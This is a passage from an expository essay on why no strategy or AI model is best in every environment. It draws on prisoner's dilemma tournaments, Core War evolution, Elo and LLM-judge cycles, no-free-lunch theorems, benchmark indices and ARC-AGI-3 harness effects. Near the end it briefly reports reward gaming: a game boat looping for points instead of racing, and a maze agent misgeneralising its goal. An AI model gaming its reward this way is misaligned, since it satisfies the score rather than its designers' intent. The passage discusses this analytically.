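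Tit-for-tat did not win a single match. It never defects more often than its opponent has, so it can only draw or lose narrowly. A program called Joss, which copies its opponent but sometimes slips in an extra defection, beat it by 230 to 225. Joss outscored its opponent in 12 matches, more than any other program, and finished 12th of 15 on points. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, found almost no relation between the number of matches a program won and its total score. (Their text credits the 12 wins to the program in 11th place, but their table of scores gives them to Joss.)

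That table also makes it possible to rerun the tournament with a different field. One entry, Downing, tried to estimate how its opponent responded to its moves. Some cooperative programs did very well against it and others very badly.

| | Tit-for-tat (1st) | Tideman and Chieruzzi (2nd) | Nydegger (3rd) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score per match | 504 | 500 | 486 |
| Score against Downing | 597 | 601 | 158 |
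| Average without Downing | 498 | 493 | 509 |

If Downing had not entered, Nydegger would have won, even though every move in the other matches would have been the same. The winner also depended on the format. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in all 756,756 possible ways, and had the three group winners play a final. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these tournaments, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program won 30%.

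Axelrod ran a second tournament with 63 programs and matches of unpredictable length. The entrants had read his analysis of the first, and tit-for-tat won again. This is better evidence of robustness than the first win, because the field was four times as large and the entrants knew which program to beat. But both tournaments used the same payoffs and scoring.

A 2004 tournament with more than 200 entries showed how much a program's success can depend on which other programs are entered. *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) reports that a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognise one another and colluded to raise the score of one member. The team's programs took the top three places.

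### Why tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable

A strategy's tournament score is its average result against a chosen set of opponents. An evolutionarily stable strategy has to withstand a few newcomers in a population of its own copies. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, argued that no strategy in that game can do this if the players do not randomise and another round is likely enough.

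How tit-for-tat compares with tit-for-two-tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, depends on which other strategies are present. If $\delta = 0.9$ and the population contains only these two types, everyone always cooperates and expects 30 points. The two types score differently only if a third is present, such as suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects in the first round and then copies its opponent. Against it, tit-for-tat expects 23.7 points because the two take turns to defect. Tit-for-two-tats expects 27 because it doesn't retaliate after the first defection, and both players cooperate from then on. If mutation keeps supplying a few suspicious players, tit-for-two-tats becomes more common.

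Tit-for-two-tats is not stable either. A player who alternates between defecting and cooperating never triggers its retaliation and scores 40.5 points on average against it, while tit-for-two-tats players average 30 against each other.

A deterministic strategy playing against itself produces only one sequence of moves. A newcomer can match it on that sequence and respond differently to every other one. Whether responding differently helps or hurts the newcomer depends on which rare types produce those other sequences, so whether even a strategy that makes up nearly the whole population persists or is replaced can depend on opponents it rarely meets.

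*Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* shows that a chance of error at every move can restore stability to a deterministic strategy, provided that the strategy is the best reply to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Mistakes make every sequence occur now and then, so differences between a newcomer's strategy and the established one no longer stay hidden.

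### Strategies that never lose

In 2012, the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that seemed to escape this dependence on the opponent. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma* calls them extortionate, because they enforce a difference between their own long-run score and the opponent's. One example uses only the result of the previous round. It cooperates with probability 11/13 after both players cooperated, 1/2 after it alone cooperated, 7/26 after it alone defected, and 0 after both defected. In a very long match, these numbers force the average scores per round to satisfy

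$$s_{\text{extortioner}} - 1 = 3\,(s_{\text{opponent}} - 1),$$

whatever the opponent does. The extortioner takes three times as much of any gain above 1, the score for constant defection.

| Opponent | Extortioner's score per round | Opponent's score per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 |
| Another extortioner | 1 | 1 |

An extortioner never does worse than its opponent in the long run. But two players of tit-for-tat score 3 each, while two extortioners score only 1 each because they cannot both take the larger share. A population of extortioners therefore scores poorly, and in a mixed field an extortioner scores well only against opponents that put up with it. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) describes such strategies as good at invading a population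 and bad at resisting invasion.

*Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity* reports a search of deterministic strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that remember three rounds. A tiny fraction are "friendly rivals", which cooperate fully with their own kind and never let an opponent finish ahead in the long run. One of them, CAPRI, displaced the other strategies in evolutionary simulations under many different settings. CAPRI is about as close to an all-round winner as this game has produced, but a strategy that never finishes behind can still score less than it could have against a particular opponent. No strategy can do as well as possible against both an opponent that punishes an opening defection forever and one that punishes an opening cooperation forever.

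### A tournament of 195 strategies

Glynatsi and colleagues tested how well success in one tournament carries over to others. They made about 11,400 random selections of between 3 and 195 strategies from an open-source library of 195, and ran four tournaments with each selection, about 45,600 in all. One had matches of fixed length, one had noise (a chance that each move flips), one had matches that could end at random after each round, and one had both noise and random endings. The table gives median ranks, from 0 for first place to 1 for last. Among the tournaments with noise or random endings, it covers only those in which the chance of each was at most 10%.

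| Type of tournament | Best strategy | Its median rank | Median rank of the best all-rounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed length | Evolved HMM 5 | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Noise | DBS | 0.000 | 0.008 |
| Random ending | Evolved FSM 16 | 0.000 | 0.013 |
| Noise and random ending | Raider | 0.022 | 0.048 |

Each type of tournament had a different leader. Evolved FSM 16 Noise 05, the all-rounder in the last column, was among the top four in every type but led none. Researchers had trained it for noisy matches, and Glynatsi and colleagues found that strategies trained or designed for noise tended to transfer best to other types of tournament. In the earlier version of the study, Glynatsi and Knight reported a median rank of 0.34 for tit-for-tat in matches of fixed length, meaning that about a third of its rivals typically finished ahead of it.

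The ranking also depended on the range of conditions. When Glynatsi and Knight let the chance of a match ending vary from 0 to 1, the strategy that always defects rose to second place among 195, with a median rank of 0.014. Many matches were then so short that defecting was the best strategy against every opponent.

In most types of tournament, the winners cooperated about as often as the average player in the same tournament. Glynatsi and colleagues therefore advise players to adapt to the population and do not recommend one level of cooperation for every environment. The trained strategies ranked high, but they might do worse against unfamiliar opponents because their designers had trained them against strategies from the same library.

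### Language models in an evolving population

Programs of this kind follow fixed rules. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, let language models choose the moves. They started with 24 players, two each of ten classic strategies and of two models, one from Google (Gemini) and one from OpenAI. After every player had met every other, they multiplied each type's numbers by the square of its score relative to the average, rounded the results and restored the total to 24. The models' instructions included the chance that the match would end after each round. These are the results after five phases with the more advanced pair of models:

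| Chance of ending | Gemini players | OpenAI players | Largest type | Gemini's cooperation rate | OpenAI's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 3 | Bayesian (7) | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 2 | 2 | None (no change) | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 16 | 0 | Gemini (16) | 2% | 96% |

"Bayesian" is a classic program that guesses which of four simple strategies it is facing and plays the best reply. The OpenAI model cooperated at nearly the same rate in long matches as in short ones. This served it slightly better than Gemini when matches lasted about ten rounds, but was fatal when most ended after one. When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, $\delta$ is 0.25, just above the threshold below which defecting is best against every opponent.

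Gemini's players changed their behaviour with the conditions, as a plant does if it can detect a dry year. This protected them in all three settings, but they did not come first in every one.

Gemini and the OpenAI model averaged almost the same score over the whole 75% tournament (2.207 and 2.171 points a move), even though the OpenAI players were gone after two phases. There were still plenty of cooperators to meet in those phases, while Gemini's players stayed on into phases where nearly everyone defected. The two averages come from different populations, so they are weak evidence of which type was fitter in either.

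Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with a small population and small models that are now old. Rounding also hides differences in fitness, because a type with two players gains a third only if its score is about 12% above average. The perfect stability at 25% could therefore occur even if the types differed in fitness, so I would not follow them in reading it as a balance point between cooperation and defection.

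### Digital Red Queen

In all these contests, people wrote or chose the opponents. In evolution, the opponents also change, as in Van Valen's Red Queen phenomenon. Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, studied this process in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Two or more programs, called warriors, run in the same 8,000-cell memory, where each can overwrite the others' instructions. The aim is to make the other warriors crash and be the last one running.

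The researchers first evolved a separate warrior program against each of 294 fixed opponents written by people. Over 1,000 steps, a language model (GPT-4.1 mini) proposed changes to the program, and the procedure kept versions that did better against that one opponent. At least one of the resulting specialists defeated or tied with 283 of the 294 human-written warriors (96.3%), but a single specialist defeated or tied with only 27.9% on average.

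They then evolved warriors in rounds, and each new warrior had to beat the starting program and all the warriors from earlier rounds. The researchers ran this procedure from 96 different starting programs and tested the winners of each round against 317 human warriors. A warrior's generality, the share of these human warriors that it defeated or tied with, rose on average over the rounds. One of the later warriors defeated 80.13% of the human warriors and defeated or tied with 84.54%, losing to the other 49. The researchers chose it as an example of a strong warrior, so its results are not directly comparable with the 27.9% average.

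When each warrior had to beat only the winner of the previous round, the runs produced many three-way cycles like rock–paper–scissors. Training warriors against up to ten earlier winners reduced the number of cycles by 77%. The yeast that lost to its own ancestor had evolved under something like the first condition, in which a competitor has to beat only the most recent winner.

Warriors from separate runs also came to perform more similarly against the human warriors, although their code stayed as varied as before. This could mean that Core War has a generally good way to play, which evolution finds from many starting points. However, the trend is weak. It appears only in the statistics of many runs, and according to the researchers' fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. The method itself also causes some slowing within each run, because each new opponent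 makes less difference as the list of opponents grows.

A warrior's generality is measured against a chosen set of opponents. The 317 human warriors came from two online collections, and hobbyists wrote them to beat other hobbyists' programs. Doing well against them is a real achievement, because it shows that a warrior's strategy carries over to opponents outside its training. But 49 programs beat the strongest example, and a collection with more programs like these would lower its score and could put another warrior ahead of it.

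### What a single rating leaves out

Developers and users often rank AI models through pairwise contests too. On sites such as Chatbot Arena, people see two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. A common way to turn the results into a ranking is the Elo system, which comes from chess. It gives each player a rating $R$ and predicts that player $i$ beats player $j$ with probability

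$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

Equal ratings predict an even contest, and a lead of 400 points predicts about ten wins for every loss.

Suppose that model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, and that each pair meets equally often. Each model wins half its contests, so the ratings that best fit the results are equal. The rating system predicts a 50% chance for every contest, even though every result is certain. More data would not help, because no three ratings can represent the cycle.

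The ratings also depend on what else is in the pool. If a second copy of C is added, and it draws with the first, A loses to two opponents and beats one, while B beats two and loses to one. The best-fitting ratings then put B about 183 points above A, with both copies of C midway between them. That gap predicts that B wins 74% of its contests with A, but A wins all of them.

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes ratings that such copies cannot distort. It treats evaluation as a game and rates each model against an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only their own mixture of choices. In the example, the equilibrium gives A, B and C a third of the weight each. If a second copy of C is added, the two copies share C's third, so the ratings stay the same. This matters in practice because developers release many similar models. However, the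 three models still get equal ratings, which cannot show which model beats which.

Cycles also appear when a language model replaces the human voters. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that judges' preferences among three answers sometimes formed a cycle, and that these inconsistencies carried over to comparisons between whole models. Many evaluations save effort by comparing every model with one fixed baseline, and the study found that the resulting ranking depended on which model was the baseline. According to *ELSPR* (2025), the problem is significant even in strong judges such as GPT-4, and six different prompt templates had brought only limited improvement.

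Some of these cycles are errors. Judges tend to favour an answer because it is shown first or second, and showing each pair in both orders reduced the inconsistency for stronger judges. *ELSPR* treats the cycles as a fault in the data used to train judges and uses a graph of the pairwise preferences to find and remove inconsistent examples.

Other cycles would remain even if the judge made no errors. Suppose three models rank, from best to worst, A, B, C for programming; B, C, A for translation; and C, A, B for summaries. A beats B on two of the three tasks, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The ranking within each task is consistent, and the cycle arises only when someone combines the tasks. Removing the cycle from the data would hide a real difference between the models.

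*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* proposes replacing the fixed baseline with a tournament that compares every model with every other, then fitting a statistical model similar to Elo to all the results. The resulting rankings agreed better with human preferences. Because a tournament of 50 models needs 1,225 pairings for every question, the study also proposes a version that chooses pairings as it goes along, which needs fewer of them and gives nearly the same results. Neither version depends on a single baseline, but a model's rating still depends on which other models take part and which questions they answer.

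## Averaging performance over all possible environments

A model's rating depends on which questions the test includes, and including every possible question might avoid this dependence. Similarly, a strategy with the highest average score over all possible environments would have a claim to be the best without reference to any particular one. But mathematicians have shown that, for a large class of problems, every strategy gets the same average score if every problem counts equally.

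### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved this for search problems. A search problem is a set of locations, each with a hidden value. A search algorithm is a rule for choosing where to look next, given the values it has found so far. For any two algorithms $a_1$ and $a_2$,

$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2).$$

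Here $f$ is one possible problem (an assignment of a value to each location), $m$ is the number of looks, and $d$ is the list of values found, in order. Any measure of success that depends only on $d$ therefore has the same average for both algorithms.

The smallest interesting case has two locations, each holding 0 or 1, which makes four possible worlds. Two algorithms search for a 1, one starting with the left location and the other with the right.

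| World (left, right) | Left first finds a 1 | Right first finds a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Never | Never |
| 0, 1 | On the second look | On the first look |
| 1, 0 | On the first look | On the second look |
| 1, 1 | On the first look | On the first look |

Each algorithm succeeds on its first look in two of the four worlds, on its second look in one, and never in the fourth. Looking left first is better in one world and worse in another by the same amount.

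With more locations, an algorithm can use what it has found to decide where to look next, but this doesn't help either. Suppose there are three locations, and an algorithm finds a 1 on the left. Four of the eight worlds are still possible. The middle location holds a 1 in two of them, and so does the right one. At every later step, exactly half of the worlds that match everything found so far have a 1 in any given unsearched location, so no rule for choosing the next location can beat another on average.

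Averaged over all problems, an algorithm that climbs towards higher values is no better at finding the highest one than an algorithm that heads downhill, and neither is better than searching at random.

### Why equal weights matter

Wolpert and Macready count a search step only when it checks a new location. Many real algorithms return to locations they have already searched, and one that wastes half its steps this way does worse than one that doesn't. The comparison also ignores computing time. But the most important assumption is that every problem has equal weight.

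If problem $f$ has probability $P(f)$, an algorithm's overall chance of success is

$$\sum_f P(f)\,P(\text{success} \mid f, a).$$

Suppose the world with a 1 only on the left has a probability of 0.4, and the other three have 0.2 each. Looking left first then succeeds on the first look 60% of the time, and looking right first only 40%. Moving the extra probability to the world with a 1 only on the right would reverse the ranking, as a change in the share of wet years could for A and B. In Wolpert and Macready's geometric description, an algorithm does well if it is aligned with the distribution of problems it faces.

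Giving every environment equal weight amounts to assuming that the world is random noise. Suppose there are 100 locations and the first 99 all hold a 1. If all $2^{100}$ patterns are equally likely, the last location is still as likely to hold a 0 as a 1. Almost none of these patterns have any regularity to exploit. Fewer than one in 1,000 of them could be produced by a computer program more than 10 binary digits shorter than the pattern, because there are too few short programs.

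Weighting environments unequally does not always favor one search order over the other. If each location independently has a 90% chance of holding a 1, the two orders still do equally well. An algorithm can gain an advantage when the values in different locations are related, or when the locations differ in a way it can exploit.

### Whether a structured world is enough

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023), Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue that the problems people want to solve share a great deal of structure. They measure structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Real data tend to have short programs, which suits neural networks because they tend to favour simple patterns. The paper also cites Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter's result, from *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011), that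 a preference for simple patterns is enough for learning when the data are simple.

Wolpert and Macready had considered the objection that real problems have structure. They accept this, but point out that the existence of structure does not by itself justify any particular algorithm. Someone has to know what the structure is and build it into the algorithm. If every probability distribution over problems counts equally, all algorithms again perform equally well on average.

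Wolpert extends the argument to choosing between algorithms in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Suppose one scientist tests several learning algorithms on held-back data and uses the one that did best, while another uses the one that did worst. Without some assumption about how the problems relate to the algorithms, there is no reason to expect the first scientist's choice to be better, even though it seems obviously so.

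In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald object that the theorems treat a learning algorithm as something that takes only data. Many standard algorithms also take a model, which is a researcher's assumption about what kinds of pattern to consider. For example, a method for fitting straight lines can be proven to do nearly as well as the best straight line, given enough data. This guarantee holds whatever the data look like, but it is of little use if no straight line fits them well. Such an algorithm is justified relative to its model, and choosing the model is a separate task that requires knowledge of the problem.

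These arguments are compatible. A preference for simple patterns has worked well in science and engineering. To anyone who already accepts that the past is a guide to the future, that success is good evidence about the world we live in. But it is no reason to call an algorithm that favors simple patterns the best across all possible worlds.

### Games that break the tie

Wolpert and Macready (2005), in *Coevolutionary free lunches*, found that some algorithms have higher average performance than others in certain coevolutionary problems, even when every problem has equal weight. In these problems, candidate players compete to produce a champion, which then faces an opponent.

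An invented game shows how this can happen. A player chooses between two moves, X and Y, and the opponent then picks one of two replies. Each of the four combinations pays the player 0 or 1, which makes 16 possible games. The opponent always picks the reply that is worse for the player, so a move succeeds only if both replies to it pay 1. Before choosing, the player may look up two of the four payoffs.

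One player looks up both replies to X, chooses X if both pay 1, and otherwise chooses Y. This succeeds in 7 of the 16 games. Another player looks up one reply to X and one reply to Y, then chooses a move whose known reply pays 1, which succeeds in only 6. Both players make the best possible choice given what they looked up, but knowing both replies to one move is more useful than knowing one reply to each move.

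The original theorem doesn't apply here because success depends on payoffs the player may not have looked up, as well as on the values found. *A No-free-lunch Framework for Coevolution*, a later paper, calls it an open question which kinds of coevolution have this property. In the invented example, checking both replies to X is also the best method in each of the 16 games, because it finds a successful move whenever there is one. In general, a method with a higher average need not be the best in every game.

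### Universal intelligence

Equal weights usually leave strategies tied, so Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave simple environments more weight. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they define an agent's intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V(\pi,\mu).$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses its actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment that a computer could simulate, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. The sum covers all such environments.
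- $V(\pi,\mu)$ is the total reward that the policy can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in binary digits of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen reference computer.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the environment's weight, which halves with each extra digit. A 10-digit program gives a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-digit program about one in a million.

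Hutter had earlier described AIXI, a theoretical agent that achieves the highest possible score but that no computer can run exactly. He proved that no agent can do better than AIXI in one environment without doing worse in another. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard notes that some agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start with knowledge of it, and he would not advise anyone to ride in a self-driving car that AIXI operated.

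The weights also depend on the reference computer. Suppose one environment rewards pressing a red button and another rewards pressing a blue one. If the red environment takes 5 digits to describe on one computer and the blue one takes 8, an agent that always presses red scores $1/32$ across the pair, and an agent that always presses blue scores $1/256$. The scores are swapped on a computer where the lengths are swapped.

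Mathematicians often ignore such differences because any general-purpose computer can imitate another by running a translation program. The translator's length limits how much $K$ can change. But a 20-bit translator allows a weight to change by a factor of a million, and translators can be any length.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter proved that for any policy a computer can follow, some reference computer brings the policy's score as close as you like to the maximum. This reference computer puts nearly all the weight on an environment that rewards the agent for following that policy and stops rewarding it if it deviates. Even a policy of doing nothing can therefore score almost perfectly, while AIXI designed for one reference computer can score close to the minimum on another.

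Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), therefore includes the choice of weights in its definition, much as Metz and colleagues included the environment in theirs. Once someone has chosen the weights, an agent's score is a mathematical fact. A natural choice of reference computer would make the ranking less arbitrary, but researchers have not agreed on one.

Practical tests require the same choice. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, estimated the score by testing agents on randomly generated programs, so they had to choose a programming language for those programs.

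### Worst cases and regret

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's aim of measuring performance across many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to weight those environments. Some criteria in decision theory need no weights. The worst-case criterion favours the strategy whose lowest score is highest. The regret criterion measures how far each strategy falls short of the best available one in each environment, and favours the strategy whose largest shortfall is smallest.

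The annual plants show that the two can disagree. M is the type whose offspring are half like A and half like B.

| | Wet year | Dry year | Worst score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 | **2** | 1 |
| M | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | **0.5** |

B has the highest worst score, while M has the smallest maximum regret. Suppose we add a very wet year, in which A leaves 6 offspring, B leaves 2 and M leaves 4. B still has the highest worst score, but A now has the smallest maximum regret, because B's rises to 4 and M's to 2. The rarity of such years makes no difference, because neither criterion uses probabilities. Both criteria still require someone to decide which environments are possible enough to include.

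A strategy's regret also depends on which other strategies it is compared with. If there are only the original two kinds of year, and we add a type D that averages 4.5 offspring in a wet year and none in a dry one, the largest regrets become 1.5 for A, 2.5 for B, 2 for M and 2 for D. Adding D changes the choice from M to A, even though D is not chosen.

Neither worst-case score nor maximum regret can rank strategies if the list contains every conceivable environment. One such environment gives every strategy nothing, so all have the same worst score. For any opening move, there could also be an opponent that punishes it forever and would have rewarded another, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy that does not randomise can therefore have the largest possible regret.

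When fewer strategies are compared, regret, or how far a strategy falls short of the best one compared on each problem, can separate strategies that tie on average under the no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose one algorithm scores 10, 0, 1, 2, ..., 9 on eleven problems, and another scores 0, 1, 2, 3, ..., 10. Both average 5 and have a worst score of 0, but the first beats the second by 10 points on one problem and never trails by more than 1. Wolpert and Macready call such a difference a "head-to-head" minimax distinction, and said in 1997 that very little was known about when it occurs.

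### One score for many benchmarks

People give AI models a tiny and highly structured subset of all possible tasks, so a model can be good at most of the tasks it is given without contradicting any of these theorems. How far a model's success on one task carries over to others is an empirical question.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests, or benchmarks, into a single Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index lists 41 benchmarks as its source. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles one that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

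$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, and $\alpha_b$ measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. For example, two benchmarks called WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

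Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together from the published scores. Because some models have taken several benchmarks, two models can receive comparable values without having taken the same tests. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

A single number can capture much of how models rank across benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73, where 1 means they rank the models identically. The index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, though its correlation with one of them was only 0.46. High correlations are partly to be expected because the index is built from these benchmarks. Many of the benchmarks also include both old and new models, and almost any test will rank a 2025 model above one from 2019.

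Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the differences between models that a single number misses. The weighted sum of benchmark scores that best accounts for the variation between models captures about half of it, and all the benchmarks count positively towards that sum. A second, much weaker pattern separates out models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The pattern is called "Claudiness" because the top five models on this measure were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

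The post gives two explanations for the dominant pattern. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or developers may be working on many separate abilities because customers want them all. Both would produce similar benchmark scores. But performance on a task no developer has worked on would depend on which explanation is right, so it can't be predicted from a high index value alone.

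The ranking also varies by subject. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index but trails by 164 to 167 on software engineering. Newer models show the same kind of reversal. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on a different general index, but GPT-6.2 Astra led on robotics, by 79 to 75, and on building interactive 3D scenes.

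Small leads on a general index should be treated with caution. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard, reports substantial measurement noise in the combined scores. Epoch AI adds that developers can tune models to particular benchmarks, and that a highly specialised model may score low on an index despite being very capable in its own field.

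### One model, two scores

Even a score on a single benchmark depends on conditions that aren't part of the benchmark's name. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small, unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. One such condition is the harness, the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results from two harnesses. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, using features OpenAI designed for its own models. The reasoning effort setting controls how much the model reasons before it answers.

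| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | **62.7%** | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | **99.9%** |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Maximum effort scored best in one harness and high effort in the other, although the 1.3-point gap in the Provider Adapter may be due to chance. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

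OpenAI had reported a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the record instead raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra are consistent with this result.

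Models therefore need to be compared on the same harness, just as the mutant alga and its ancestor needed to be compared at the same level of stress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of 99.9% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol broke this rule and was widely repeated, including in TNW's own coverage. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement but smaller than the one reported.

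Neither of Astra's scores is the true one, because they serve different purposes. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to find out what a model can do with the tools its developer built for it. Someone who wants to use Astra in OpenAI's own products may care more about the Provider Adapter score. Whether the harness belongs to the environment or to the player is partly a matter of definition, so the scores can be described either as one model's results in two environments or as two different systems' results on the same games.

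At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the model that created artificial general intelligence, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize does not make that claim. It defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra did well on action efficiency, using fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels in the Provider Adapter. But the games have fixed rules and definite goals, which many human skills lack. ARC Prize's definition also covers only skills that humans can acquire, so a system could meet it without being the best, or even good, in most of the environments that Wolpert and Macready averaged over.

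## What this means for choosing an AI system's objective function

The last section compared AI systems by scores that someone else had chosen. Anyone who builds a system also has to choose how to score outcomes, and the rule they write for this is called an objective function. An objective function is a standard for judging results, while a strategy is a way of acting, so the standard can stay the same across environments even when the best way to meet it changes. The lack of a strategy that is best in every environment therefore doesn't rule out an objective function that is right in every environment.

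### Goals, rewards and policies

Researchers once trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the mouse still tended to go to the top right corner. Three things are easy to confuse here:

- The outcome the researchers wanted was for the mouse to reach the cheese, wherever it was.
- The reward was the score the mouse received in training, which it got for reaching the cheese.
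- The policy was the rule by which the trained mouse chose its moves, which amounted to heading for the top right.

The reward matched the outcome the researchers wanted, but the policy worked only if the cheese was in its usual place. Moving the cheese around during training would probably have fixed this. In other cases the reward itself is the problem. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) mentions a racing boat in a video game that looped in place to collect points instead of winning the race. More varied training might not have helped, because looping did earn points. A score can also be narrower than the aim, as when a Core War program in *Digital Red Queen* (2026) beat the one opponent it had evolved against but lost to most others.

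Even if the reward is right and training works perfectly, the best policy can differ between environments. For example, moving the walls of a maze can change the best route to the same cheese. *Information-theoretic analysis of world models in optimal reward maximizers* (2026) assumes no prior knowledge of the environment, so all possible effects of each action are equally likely. Under that assumption, any one policy is the best for a given goal in only a small share of the possible environments.

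Suppose a system can face 10 situations, with two possible actions in each. There are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies that always take the same action in the same situation. If the goal concerns only which situations the system reaches, swapping the effects of the two actions in any situation gives another, equally likely environment, so no policy is best more often than any other. Each is therefore best in about one environment in 1,024, although the goal is the same in all of them. The no-free-lunch theorems also compare search methods under a fixed measure of success, so they give no reason to change the goal when the environment changes.

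### Preferences that depend on the context

Sometimes what people want changes too. Suppose a heating system's owner prefers 21 °C to 17 °C by day and 17 °C to 21 °C at night. The preference reverses, but a single function can represent it:

| Score | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 21 °C | 1 | 0 |
| 17 °C | 0 | 1 |

A fixed objective function can take both an outcome and a context as inputs, as $W(X,E)$ does with type and environment. $W$ gives type A a fitness of 3 in a wet year and 1 in a dry year. Any context-dependent preference can be written this way, so preferences that vary do not rule out a fixed objective function.

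However, an objective function that includes context can still omit features that matter. If the owner falls ill and wants 24 °C at night, a function that depends only on the time of day will give the wrong answer. The designer has to know which features of the context matter, and the system has to be able to detect them.

The relevant context can include the past. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* asks whether there are tasks that no Markov reward can express, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state of affairs. An invented example shows that there are. A delivery robot drives down two streets, and its designer wants it to keep to the same side in both but doesn't mind which side. Suppose the reward for each street depends only on the side the robot uses there. Write $a_L$ and $a_R$ for the rewards for left and right in the first street, and $b_L$ and $b_R$ for those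 in the second. Then

$$(a_L + b_L) + (a_R + b_R) = (a_L + b_R) + (a_R + b_L).$$

The left-hand side adds up the totals for the two routes the designer wants, and the right-hand side does the same for the two routes that switch sides. The sums are equal, so the wanted routes cannot both score higher than the unwanted ones. If the function also takes the robot's earlier choice as an input, it can avoid this problem by giving a point for staying on the same side.

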